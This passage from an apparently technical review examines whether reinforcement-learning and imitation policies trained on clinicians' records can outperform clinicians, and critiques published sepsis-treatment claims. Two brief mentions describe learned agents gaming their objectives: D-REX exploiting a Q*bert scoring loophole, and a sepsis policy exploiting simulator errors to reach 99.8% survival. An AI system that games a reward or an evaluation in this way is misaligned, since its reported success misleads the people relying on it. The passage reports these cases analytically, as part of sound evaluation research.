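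The remedy therefore depends mainly on classifying the overrides correctly. If the classifier correctly labels all 35 as capability overrides and the program sets them aside, the 15 acceptances clearly favour the drug. If it mislabels them as judgement overrides, they count as evidence against the drug. The classifier has no information on whether the drug is better, and the records would look much the same if the 35 overrides were right and the 15 acceptances came from clinicians who accept advice without thinking. Singh and colleagues describe such a clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations.

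The capability scores may not settle the matter either, because the framework estimates them from the same decisions:

1. Hold the reward fixed, and give each clinician a higher score the better the reward predicts her decisions.
2. Hold the scores fixed, and update the reward with more weight on the clinicians who have high scores.
3. Repeat.

If all 50 clinicians start with equal weight, the first reward favours referral. It predicts the 35 overrides well and the 15 acceptances badly, so the clinicians who overrode the advice get higher scores, and the next reward favours referral even more. If experienced clinicians instead start with high scores because of their credentials, the program can settle on the drug, so the answer would depend on the starting scores.

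*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the 2026 method from the previous section, instead handles unreliable experts by giving each expert a multiplier in the Bradley–Terry model. A negative multiplier reverses the expert's answers, which could reproduce 35 overrides of a better option. But reversing the reward and all the multipliers together would fit the records equally well, so the method also needs some outside reason to trust one group over the other.

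Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose checking the finished reward against patients' outcomes. If the treatments it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about capability. They also warn that their weighting would strengthen any mistake that the most capable clinicians share. Once a system stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can't accept it, so nobody can tell from the records if dropping it was a mistake. They suggest occasionally showing some of the dropped recommendations.

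Singh and colleagues report no validation of the framework, though they say testing is under way. The figure of 35 out of 50 clinicians is a hypothetical example.

### Weighting training records by capability

A companion proposal applies capability scores to reinforcement learning directly. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, give each record from clinician $i$ the weight

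$$w_i=e^{b\kappa_i}$$

when they train a policy by offline Q-learning. At $b=0$ every record counts equally, and a very large $b$ leaves only the highest-scoring clinician. The score here comes from patients' outcomes and can be negative.

They tested this on synthetic patients with three types of simulated clinicians. Half the patients had clinicians who were slow to increase treatment, 30% had clinicians who stayed closer to the guidelines, and 20% had clinicians who also contacted patients between visits. The scores ranked the three types correctly. For diabetes, the best type scored 0.83 and the worst −1.41. With $b=2.5$, a record from the best type counted about 270 times as much as one from the worst, so the policy learned almost nothing from half the patients.

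The table shows the percentage of simulated patients who reached sustained control of their condition. The tiered reward gives credit for partial improvement as well as full control, while the terminal reward depends only on the final result.

| Training | Diabetes | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 27% | 14% |
| Equal weights, tiered reward | 16% | 14% |
| Capability weights, tiered reward | 17% | 12% |
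| Capability weights, terminal reward | 42% | 18% |

Most of the 15-point gain in diabetes control that the abstract attributes to capability weighting, from 27% to 42%, could have come from a change in the reward. The policy that reached 42% had a different reward as well as different weights, and the table has no policy with equal weights and the terminal reward. With the same tiered reward, weighting raised diabetes control by one point and lowered blood pressure control by two.

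The exponential weights would also magnify errors in the scores. With $b=2.5$, a score that is 0.5 too high gives a clinician's records 3.5 times the weight they should have. In the simulation, each type of clinician had hundreds of patients, so the scores were precise. Singh and colleagues warn that real clinicians have fewer patients each, and that a policy could imitate clinicians who were just lucky.

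### When better clinicians treat sicker patients

A doctor's score can be precise and still wrong if hospitals send the hardest cases to the best doctors.

| | Severe cases | Deaths | Mild cases | Deaths | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 20 (25%) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 21% |
| Doctor B | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 15% |

Doctor A has better results with both kinds of patient, but Doctor B has the lower overall mortality. A score based on overall mortality would give B's records more weight, and the policy would learn B's less successful way of treating severe cases.

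Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem if the record shows who was severely ill. Singh and colleagues say in their override paper that any use of outcomes needs this kind of statistical adjustment, but they don't develop the methods. Adjustment can't correct for frailty or other signs of illness that nobody recorded. ILEED avoids the problem by relying on agreement between doctors instead of outcomes, but it can therefore rate doctors as skilled when they share a common error.

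Hospitals could compare doctors more fairly using shifts in which whoever is on duty treats the patients, because the doctors would have more similar patients. Even then, distinguishing a doctor with 15% patient mortality from one with 18% would require about 2,400 patients per doctor, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

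## How a learned policy could outperform its clinicians

"Outperforming clinicians" can mean doing better than the average clinician, the best clinician, or the best decisions found across all of them. Suppose ten doctors treat similar patients, and survival averages 80% overall and 88% under the best doctor. A policy with 83% survival beats the average doctor but not the best one. A stricter standard is a policy that always chooses the best treatment any of the ten gave to patients in the same state. Such a policy could save more than 88% of patients, because even the best doctor probably handles some situations worse than a colleague does.

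*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to beat the best expert who supplied its data. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) distinguishes between beating the average demonstration and beating the best one. A policy can beat the best demonstration on a video game score, but not when the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, because every survivor's trajectory already has the highest possible score.

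The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert. It sometimes can, and methods that use more information than the clinicians' choices have other ways to outperform the clinicians.

| Source of improvement | What it requires | Can pure imitation use it? | Clinician error that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing independent errors | The right treatment is the most common choice | Yes, by always taking the most common choice | A mistake that most clinicians share |
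| Combining strengths | Some clinician handles each decision well, and the data show which one | Sometimes | A decision that every clinician handles badly |
| Learning from outcomes | Enough comparable patients received the better treatment | No | A mistake that clinicians make with nearly every patient |
| Extrapolating a reward | An accurate reward, and clinicians who fall well short of the best policy | No | A habit that the learned reward treats as a goal |

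### Removing independent errors

Suppose five clinicians each choose between two treatments for the same patient, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.84$$

The majority's advantage grows over a course of treatment. The majority would get six decisions in a row right 34% of the time, compared with 12% for a single clinician. But this result depends on how often the clinicians are right and whether they make the same mistakes.

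| Clinicians' errors | Each clinician is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% |
| Independent | 40% | 32% |
| All five wrong about the same patients | 70% | 70% |
| All five wrong about the same 20% of patients, otherwise independent | 70% | 79% |

In the last row, adding more clinicians could never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. A majority can also be less accurate than its best doctor. If four of the five are right 70% of the time and the fifth is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time.

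A cloned policy gets this benefit only if it takes the most common choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the experts face the same mix of cases, a model that reproduces the whole spread of their choices never beats the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. Taking the most common choice can even improve on a single expert if she usually chooses correctly and her errors are random.

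They tested this on chess, using a database of about a billion online games between people. One model learned only from players rated 1000 or below, and another from players rated up to 1300. When the models nearly always played their highest-probability move, both reached a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer independent errors to remove.

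The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. The first model's estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. If treatment works similarly, following the majority choice would help most at the few decisions where an occasional mistake is dangerous.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, yet a language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is consistent with the 40% row in the table, which assumes only two options. When there are more options, the wrong answers can be split among them. If 40% of doctors give the right dose and the rest divide evenly among four wrong ones, each wrong dose gets only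 15%, so the right dose is still the most common.

Doctors' errors are less likely to scatter in this way because doctors share guidelines, training and local habits. Those who give the wrong dose may well give the same one. Hospital records also rarely contain five independent decisions about one patient, so the model has to pool decisions about similar patients. The most common choice can then be wrong for a patient who differs from the others in a way that the record omits.

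### Combining different clinicians' strengths

A learned policy can outperform every doctor it learns from if the doctors are good at different things. Suppose a heart specialist chooses correctly for 90% of heart patients and 50% of liver patients, and a liver specialist does the reverse. Each would be right 70% of the time on an equal mix of patients. If each sees 80% of the patients in her own specialty and the other sees the rest, 82% of the recorded decisions for each group are correct ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5$). A policy that copies the recorded proportions for each group is therefore right 82% of the time on the equal mix.

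This is possible because the specialists see different patients. Abreu and colleagues show that for such a policy to beat two experts $a$ and $b$, it must be true that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\right]>0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is the expected reward when expert $a$ handles case $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of records of such cases that come from that expert. Copying brings a gain only if experts tend to supply more of the data where they are better. If the hospital assigned patients at random, the second bracket would be zero and there would be no gain.

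Patients may still gain nothing from the policy. The hospital in the example already sends most patients to the right specialist, so 82% of its decisions are correct, the same share as under the policy. The policy would help most in a hospital with only one of the two specialists.

Strengths can also differ between stages of treatment. Suppose two doctors each treat their own patients through two decisions.

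| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients stable after the first treatment | 80% | 50% |
| Survival of stable patients after the second treatment | 70% | 90% |
| Survival of unstable patients after the second treatment | 40% | 60% |
| Overall survival | 64% | 75% |

Doctor A is better at the first decision and Doctor B at the second. Giving A's first treatment and then B's second would save $0.8\times90\%+0.2\times60\%=84\%$ of patients, more than either doctor does.

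Cloning does not find this combination. With equal numbers of patients from each doctor, a policy that copies the recorded proportions gives 69.5% survival, the average of the two doctors' rates. A policy that always takes the most common choice does no better. Doctor A stabilises more patients, so 80 of every 130 records of stable patients are hers, and the policy would choose her weaker second treatment for them. Even if it started with her better first treatment, only 68% of patients would survive.

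Q-learning finds the combination by working backwards. It first learns from outcomes that B's second treatment is better in both states, which gives the stable state a value of 90% and the unstable state a value of 60%. A's first treatment then has a value of 84% and B's has 75%, so Q-learning chooses A's.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this trajectory stitching. Methods that imitate whole recorded sequences are weaker at it because they may fail to combine parts of different trajectories. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) attributes the ability to stitch to dynamic programming, the same backward calculation of values described earlier. Cloning can also benefit from stitching if the trajectories are combined beforehand. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*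 (2022) joins parts of recorded trajectories into better ones, then clones those. ILEED, described in the previous section, combines demonstrators' strengths state by state without using outcomes, but it relies on weak demonstrators choosing at random.

Stitching also assumes that the recorded state is complete where the trajectories join. Doctor A may stabilise her patients with large amounts of fluid that harm their lungs the next day. If the state leaves out earlier fluids, her stable patients look the same as B's, but B's second treatment might save fewer than 90% of them. No patient received A's first treatment and B's second, so the records can't show this directly, and plain importance sampling would have no matching patients from which to estimate the policy's value.

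### Learning from outcomes the clinicians could not see

A doctor has to choose a treatment before she knows how it will turn out, but the database records how it turned out for many similar patients, including other doctors' patients.

Suppose that among 1,000 comparable patients, 700 received the usual treatment and 80% survived, while 300 received an alternative and 86% survived. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in survival runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points. If one doctor treated 20 of these patients, 14 with the usual treatment and 6 with the alternative, her estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about 35 points. Even with careful follow-up, she could not have learned from her own patients that the alternative was better.

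Pure imitation ignores patient outcomes, so it would recommend the usual treatment even when another works better. Learning from outcomes can correct a mistake that most clinicians make, as long as enough of them do something else. The patients who received each treatment have to be comparable, though, because hidden confounding can make the worse treatment look better.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They measure how well the data cover the best policy with a number $C^*$. It is 1 if the data come from the best policy, and 50 if that policy would produce some combination of state and treatment 50 times as often as it appears in the data. With $N$ recorded steps, $|S|$ possible states and an effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, the bounds on the shortfall from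 the best policy are, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\text{offline learning: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

The first term of the cloning bound does not contain $N$, so more records do not reduce it. If total reward can't exceed 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and $C^*$ is 1.05, that term is 0.5. The bound for offline learning shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. Both are worst-case bounds rather than forecasts, and they assume that the recorded state is complete.

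Reinforcement learning has no such advantage if the clinicians already follow the best policy. Kumar and colleagues show that when $C^*=1$ and nothing further is assumed about the task, no method can improve on cloning by more than a logarithmic factor. In their experiments with robots, mazes and Atari games, offline learning did better when rewards were rare or the data were noisy. In medicine, survival is a rare reward and clinicians' decisions are noisy, but there is also hidden confounding, which was absent from those experiments.

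### Treatments that clinicians rarely tried

Few patients may have received the better treatment. If clinicians gave the best treatment to only 2% of patients in some state, and the best policy would reach that state about as often as the clinicians did, $C^*$ is at least 50. The main term of the offline bound then requires 50 times as many records as with $C^*=1$. If no clinician gave the treatment in that state, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

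Conservative methods deal with this uncertainty by subtracting a penalty from the value of rarely used treatments. The penalty that Kumar and colleagues analyse shrinks as the number of examples grows. A simplified version is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients who received the treatment. In the sepsis review by Ji and colleagues, all six patients on a rare combination survived, compared with 148 of 161 on the common treatment. The penalised values are

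$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt6}\approx0.59\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{148}{161}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{161}}\approx0.84$$

so the policy keeps the common treatment. This avoids a recommendation based on six lucky patients, but it would also reject a real improvement. Under this rule, a treatment that saved everyone would need at least 40 recorded patients before the policy preferred it. Offline methods are therefore much better at finding an underused treatment than a nearly unused one. For the latter, a trial would be more informative than a less cautious algorithm.

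### Extrapolating a reward

A policy could also achieve the clinicians' goals better than they do. If a reward captures those goals, reinforcement learning can look for treatment sequences that score higher than any the clinicians demonstrated.

The classic inverse method can't reliably outperform clinicians because it matches their feature totals. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that a policy that matches an expert's totals performs close to the expert's level, even when that level is poor. They showed that a learned policy can do better than the expert if we know whether each feature helps or harms, even if we don't know how much it matters.

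Their method scores every feature so that more is better, then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the expert:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\left[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\right]$$

Here $\mu(\psi)$ is the vector of feature totals under policy $\psi$, and $\mu_E$ is the same vector for the expert. The policy $\psi$ may be a random mixture of policies. The weights $w$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner minimum uses the weights least favourable to the new policy. The algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which its policies do worst relative to the expert, then finds the best policy for the new weights.

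Suppose clinicians keep blood pressure in range for 14 hours a day and keep patients off the ventilator for 8. One policy achieves 18 and 9 hours, and another achieves 20 and 6. The first policy improves on the clinicians by at least 1 hour however the two goals are weighted, but the second does 2 hours worse than them if only time off the ventilator matters. The method therefore chooses the first policy, without anyone having to specify the weights.

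The value $v^*$ is never negative, so the learned policy is at least as good as the expert, apart from estimation errors. But $v^*$ is zero if every policy that beats the expert on one feature does worse on another, as would happen if only the second policy were available. The guarantee fails if a feature has the wrong sign or the list omits something important. Syed and Schapire tested the method on a small driving simulation, not on patients.

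Brown and colleagues give a condition for a reward learned from demonstrations. Let $\hat R$ be the learned reward and $R^*$ the true one, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. The new policy $\hat\pi$ is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations' average if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)>\varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy under the true reward. On the right, $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the new policy's feature totals and the best policy's. The last term covers errors in the reward, which can add up at every step.

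With a discount factor of 0.99, $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, so an error of 0.01 in the reward becomes 2 units of return. If every step earns between 0 and 1, the total can reach 100, and a shortfall of just over 2 units satisfies the condition when $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is zero. If only survival earns a reward, the total can't exceed 1, so the condition can never hold with an error that large. For example, if the best policy would save 97% of patients and clinicians save 94%, the error would have to be below $0.03/200=0.00015$ in every state. For a stay of 18 steps, the multiplier is only about 33 because the errors have less time to add up, but the limit is still only about 0.0009.

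The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can outperform its clinicians without meeting it. Under this condition, a guarantee is harder to obtain when the clinicians are already good. Rankings can help by making the reward more accurate. If each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining possible weights, seven comparisons rule out more than 99% of them, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real comparisons don't rule out weights at random.

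D-REX ranks policies without asking anyone to compare them. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, on the assumption that noisier versions perform worse. It learns a reward from that ranking and uses the reward to train a new policy. In tests with demonstrations from partly trained programs, the best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. The exception was the game Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the best demonstration's 14. In the game Q\*bert, the policy scored 22,544 against 850, but it did so by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

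In a hospital, D-REX's main assumption could fail for the mistakes a better policy should correct. If doctors habitually give the lowest dose of fluid, random changes can only raise it. Some of the noisier policies might then be better for patients, but D-REX would rank them lower and learn a reward that favours the habit. It also trained its final policies by trial and error in simulators, which is not an option with real patients.

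Later work still relies on games and simulators. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a program for exploring states outside the demonstrations, and it outperformed the experts on Atari games and simulated physical tasks. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to surpass suboptimal demonstrators.

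### When clinicians know more than the record

A policy can be the best possible given the recorded information and still do worse than the clinicians. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that this can happen even with data from a large, perfectly run trial. Randomisation removes confounding, but it does not give the policy information that only the clinicians have.

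*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022) illustrates the problem with a numerical example that is easy to put in medical terms. Half of the patients have a finding that the database records, and half have a finding that only the doctor notices. The two findings are independent.

| Recorded finding | Finding only the doctor notices | Reward if treated | Reward if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
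| Present | Present | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Present | Absent | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| Absent | Present | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The doctors treat exactly the patients with the unrecorded finding and earn an average reward of 0.6. The best policy based on the record alone treats everyone with the recorded finding and nobody else, and averages 0.4. A policy that also uses the doctor's intended choice can follow that choice when the recorded finding is present and do the opposite when it is absent. This policy averages 1.0, the highest possible value here.

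The doctor's choice is useful even when it is wrong, because it reveals what she noticed. A policy that uses her choice beats the record-only policy if, in some recorded state, doctors treat some patients and not others, and the better option on average differs between the two groups. It beats the doctors if, in some recorded state, either the patients they treat or those they don't would do better on average with the opposite choice. The two gains can come from different states. Learning such a policy from ordinary records requires extra assumptions, since the records don't show what would have happened if the doctor had been overruled.

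The doctor would have to state her choice every time before the system gave its own. Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that this would work over a long course of treatment, because a doctor whom the system keeps overruling has little reason to think carefully about her answer. They propose following the doctor at first and switching to the algorithm when that becomes more beneficial. The switch can happen at a different time for each patient, or not at all. The best such rule does at least as well as the doctor or the algorithm alone, but a rule estimated from limited data may not.

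Their case study uses the design of a chronic back pain trial in which 630 patients received either the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care, followed three months later by either exercise with manual therapy or a psychological therapy. The trial did not record what the physicians would have recommended, so the researchers assume a further 1,000 patients whose physicians chose treatments freely. Future trials could record these recommendations by asking each physician before randomising the patient.

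## Evidence for policies said to outperform clinicians

Several research groups have reported that their policies would treat patients better than clinicians do. The strength of the evidence for such a claim depends partly on the kind of study. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective estimate | Past patients' outcomes, reweighted or modelled to represent the new policy | Nobody followed the policy |
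| Simulator | Simulated patients under each policy | The simulator may be wrong about the treatments |
| Reader study | Clinicians' decisions on stored cases, with and without advice | No patient receives the treatment |
| Prospective trial | Patients treated with the system and, ideally, without it | Small trials often lack a comparison group |

Most claims that a policy outperforms clinicians in treating sepsis, including the lower mortality estimated for Smart Imitator, are retrospective. Testing a policy in a simulator adds evidence beyond a retrospective estimate only if the simulator contains knowledge from another source. Both simulator studies in this section trained their simulators on hospital records, so hidden confounding in the records carries over to the simulators.

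### The AI Clinician's estimate

Many later sepsis studies copied or reacted to the AI Clinician, a model introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The paper used clinicians' decisions from 17,083 MIMIC admissions and set the reward at 100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. The developers used 80% of the admissions to build 500 versions of the model, each of which grouped patients into states differently. They estimated each version's value on the other 20% by weighted importance sampling and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound.

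They then tested this version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the AI policy. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the clinicians.

If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 92% survival. About 84% of these patients actually survived their hospital stay, so the policy would have prevented roughly half of the deaths. That would be a remarkable result for a change in the doses of two existing treatments. According to the same paper, all attempts over 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

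### The dispute over the estimate

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers' reply (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), discusses this no-treatment policy at some length.

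Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for this zero-drug policy comes from only the healthiest patients, a problem Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018. But the same estimator produced the AI Clinician's 84.5.

The developers argue that their policy can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They add that the clinicians' policy is closer than their own to the zero-drug policy, yet has the lowest value of the three. I don't find either argument convincing. A policy that recommends high doses for severely ill patients could still get most of its weight from patients who never became severely ill. And when the estimator evaluates clinicians on their own records, it weights every patient equally, so the clinicians' value can't rise from giving healthy patients more weight.

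In the study, clinicians gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. If these matches were independent, both doses would match in about 21% of four-hour windows, and the chance of matching in 14 windows in a row, about the average length of a trajectory, would be less than one in a billion. Any patients whose treatment matched throughout probably had short stays or needed little treatment. The developers could test this by comparing the initial severity of illness in the patients given most of the weight with that in everyone else.

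The reply also says that the system recommends only treatments that clinicians chose fairly often. Clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237, nearly a third. The recommendation based on six patients, which Ji and colleagues found in their replication, came from a state where clinicians gave the treatment this rarely.

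To show that their patient model was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues simulated stays under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay also matched closely. This is a good check on the model's predictions for usual care. But if few patients received a treatment, the model could be badly wrong about its effects without changing either number much.

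The critique had weaknesses too. According to the reply, Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether the original analysis is reproducible, and they leave out the decision whether to start a treatment. The developers accept that four-hour steps are coarse. They also stress that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

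### Lower mortality where doctors agreed with the policy

The 2018 study's second argument didn't depend on importance sampling. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, and rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a different policy.

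The pattern can appear even when the choice of dose makes no difference, so it is not direct evidence that following the policy saves lives, even though the data come from real patients. Suppose that, whatever dose they get, 5% of 800 mildly ill patients die and half of 200 severely ill patients die.

| Patients | Treated as the policy recommends | Deaths | Treated differently | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
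| Mildly ill | 720 | 36 (5%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 40 | 20 (50%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| All | 760 | 56 (7%) | 240 | 84 (35%) |

Overall mortality is about five times as high among patients whose treatment differed from the policy. This is because the doctor and the policy usually agree on mildly ill patients, for whom both recommend no vasopressor. Severely ill patients get large doses that vary from doctor to doctor, so the policy's dose can differ more from the doctor's, in either direction. This explanation applies even to a policy that recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give.

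Decisions to limit treatment could add to the pattern. When clinicians gave a different vasopressor dose from the one the AI Clinician recommended, they gave less in 75% of cases. Some of these patients may have resembled the man in Ji and colleagues' review who had advanced lung cancer and whose family and doctors decided against aggressive treatment. Such patients receive less than the policy recommends and then die for reasons other than the low dose.

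Adjusting for severity would remove the difference in the table, but with real records it works only for the severity that somebody recorded.

### The "superhuman" sepsis policy

In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) tried to address some criticisms of the AI Clinician. They shortened the time step to one hour and avoided importance sampling. Their algorithm learns the distribution of possible returns for each treatment, not just the average, so that doctors can see how risky a treatment is. However, they still chose treatments by average return and didn't use the distribution to avoid risk.

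They evaluated the policy as follows:

1. Divide the MIMIC patients into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), and sort their hourly measurements into 600 states.
2. Build one simulator from each set, using how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment.
3. Learn a policy in the training simulator.
4. Run 10,000 simulated patients through each simulator under the learned policy, and again under the clinicians' policy.

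The table shows the percentage of simulated patients who recovered.

| Outcome and simulator | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, training | 88.47% | 99.80% |
| 90 days, test | 85.41% | 88.76% |
| 28 days, training | 89.63% | 99.95% |
| 28 days, test | 89.57% | 87.08% |

The word "superhuman" refers to the second row, where the learned policy leads clinicians by 3.35 percentage points. In the fourth row it trails them by 2.49 points. A patient who is alive at 90 days was also alive at 28, so a single policy can't have higher survival at the later date. The two figures may come from separately trained policies, but it would still be odd for a method to beat clinicians at 90 days and do worse than them at 28.

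The algorithm saved 99.8% of patients with sepsis in the training simulator, which no dosing policy could do in reality, so it must have exploited errors in the simulator. Böck and colleagues report that a treatment that was good in one simulator could be bad in the other. When they repeated the process with ten random divisions of the data, the learned policies' recovery rates on the test data fell to about the clinicians' level.

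Even under the clinicians' policy, the recovery rate was 3.06 percentage points higher in the training simulator than in the test simulator, a gap nearly as large as the claimed improvement. With 10,000 simulated patients per policy, chance differences between simulated patients change the rate by only about one point either way. But the uncertainty about the simulator itself comes from the limited number of real patients, so simulating more patients can't reduce it.

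The clinicians in this comparison were also simulated, by drawing treatments at random in the recorded proportions. Like a cloned policy, this method leaves out the doctors' reasons for each choice, so the simulated clinicians are easier to outperform than real ones.

### Reading a table of policy values

*Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (Miao, Shahbaba and Qu, 2025) presents P4L, a method for settings where patients with the same measurements may respond differently to treatment. P4L assigns each patient a set of hidden characteristics and favors assigning the same ones to similar patients. This lets it learn individual policies while still pooling data.

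They tested it on 16,356 MIMIC sepsis patients with nine dose combinations. The reward at each step was the negative of the next SOFA score, so a value closer to zero means less organ failure. They learned a personalised simulator for each patient, then trained the policies on 1,000 randomly chosen admissions and estimated their values in the simulators. They repeated this five times.

| Policy | Estimated value | Reported standard error |
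|---|---|---|
| P4L | −5.40 | 2.10 |
| Clinicians | −6.13 | 1.82 |
| Auto-clustered policy iteration | −6.54 | 2.31 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | −7.09 | 2.65 |
| V-learning | −7.32 | 2.55 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that their approach leads to better decisions in sepsis treatment. P4L has the best estimated value, 0.73 above the clinicians'. But if the two estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be $\sqrt{2.10^2+1.82^2}\approx2.8$, and a 95% interval would run from about −4.7 to 6.2. P4L could then be much better or much worse than the clinicians.

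The estimates aren't fully independent, because each repetition evaluated all the policies on the same sample. If a sample of sicker patients lowers every policy's value, the differences between policies could be much more precise than the values. Researchers can check this by calculating the difference within each repetition and reporting how much it varies. The paper gives only a separate standard error for each policy, which leaves the comparison unresolved.

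The scores of the three learned policies that fell below the clinicians' are just as uncertain, so they don't prove that these policies would harm patients. They do make it harder to argue that reinforcement learning generally beats clinicians on these records.

The value also mainly measures short-term organ function rather than survival. With the study's discount factor of 0.8, a SOFA score three days later has less than 2% of the weight of the next one. A policy could therefore improve organ function over the first day and get a good value even if more of its patients eventually died.

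### When the ranking depends on the metric

A reliable estimator should at least rank obviously bad policies below good ones. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this on MIMIC sepsis records in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*. They compared ten policies on nine metrics, in 13 patient groups and with three rewards, using five random starts each, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

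Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, and one was a supervised model that predicted clinicians' doses. The other five were naive rules, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum. The table shows some results for a reward based on NEWS2, an early warning score that hospitals use to detect deterioration. The reward at each step falls as the patient's condition gets worse, with a further penalty for death. Values closer to zero are better.

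| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Supervised model | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The clinicians' actual average return was −4.39. Choosing doses at random scored better than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. Every policy in the table scored much better than the clinicians under the doubly robust estimate, and giving everyone the maximum dose scored second best. Neither result is clinically plausible, so the deep Q-network's good scores on the same two metrics aren't persuasive. The network also agreed little with clinicians, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.06, compared with 0.31 for the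 supervised model.

The best algorithm also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network won most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning won most often with the survival reward. With a reward based on SOFA and lactate, every reinforcement learning policy won less often than the supervised model. A research group that tried only one reward and one metric could have reported any of several algorithms as the best.

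Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model of the behaviour policy. The trajectories with the smallest estimated probabilities get the most weight, and the model's estimates tended to be least accurate for them. If the true probability of a treatment is 4% but the model estimates 1%, the patient's weight is four times what it should be, and such errors multiply over a stay. Calibrating the model, which normally improves predicted probabilities, pushed more of them towards zero and made the largest weights even larger.

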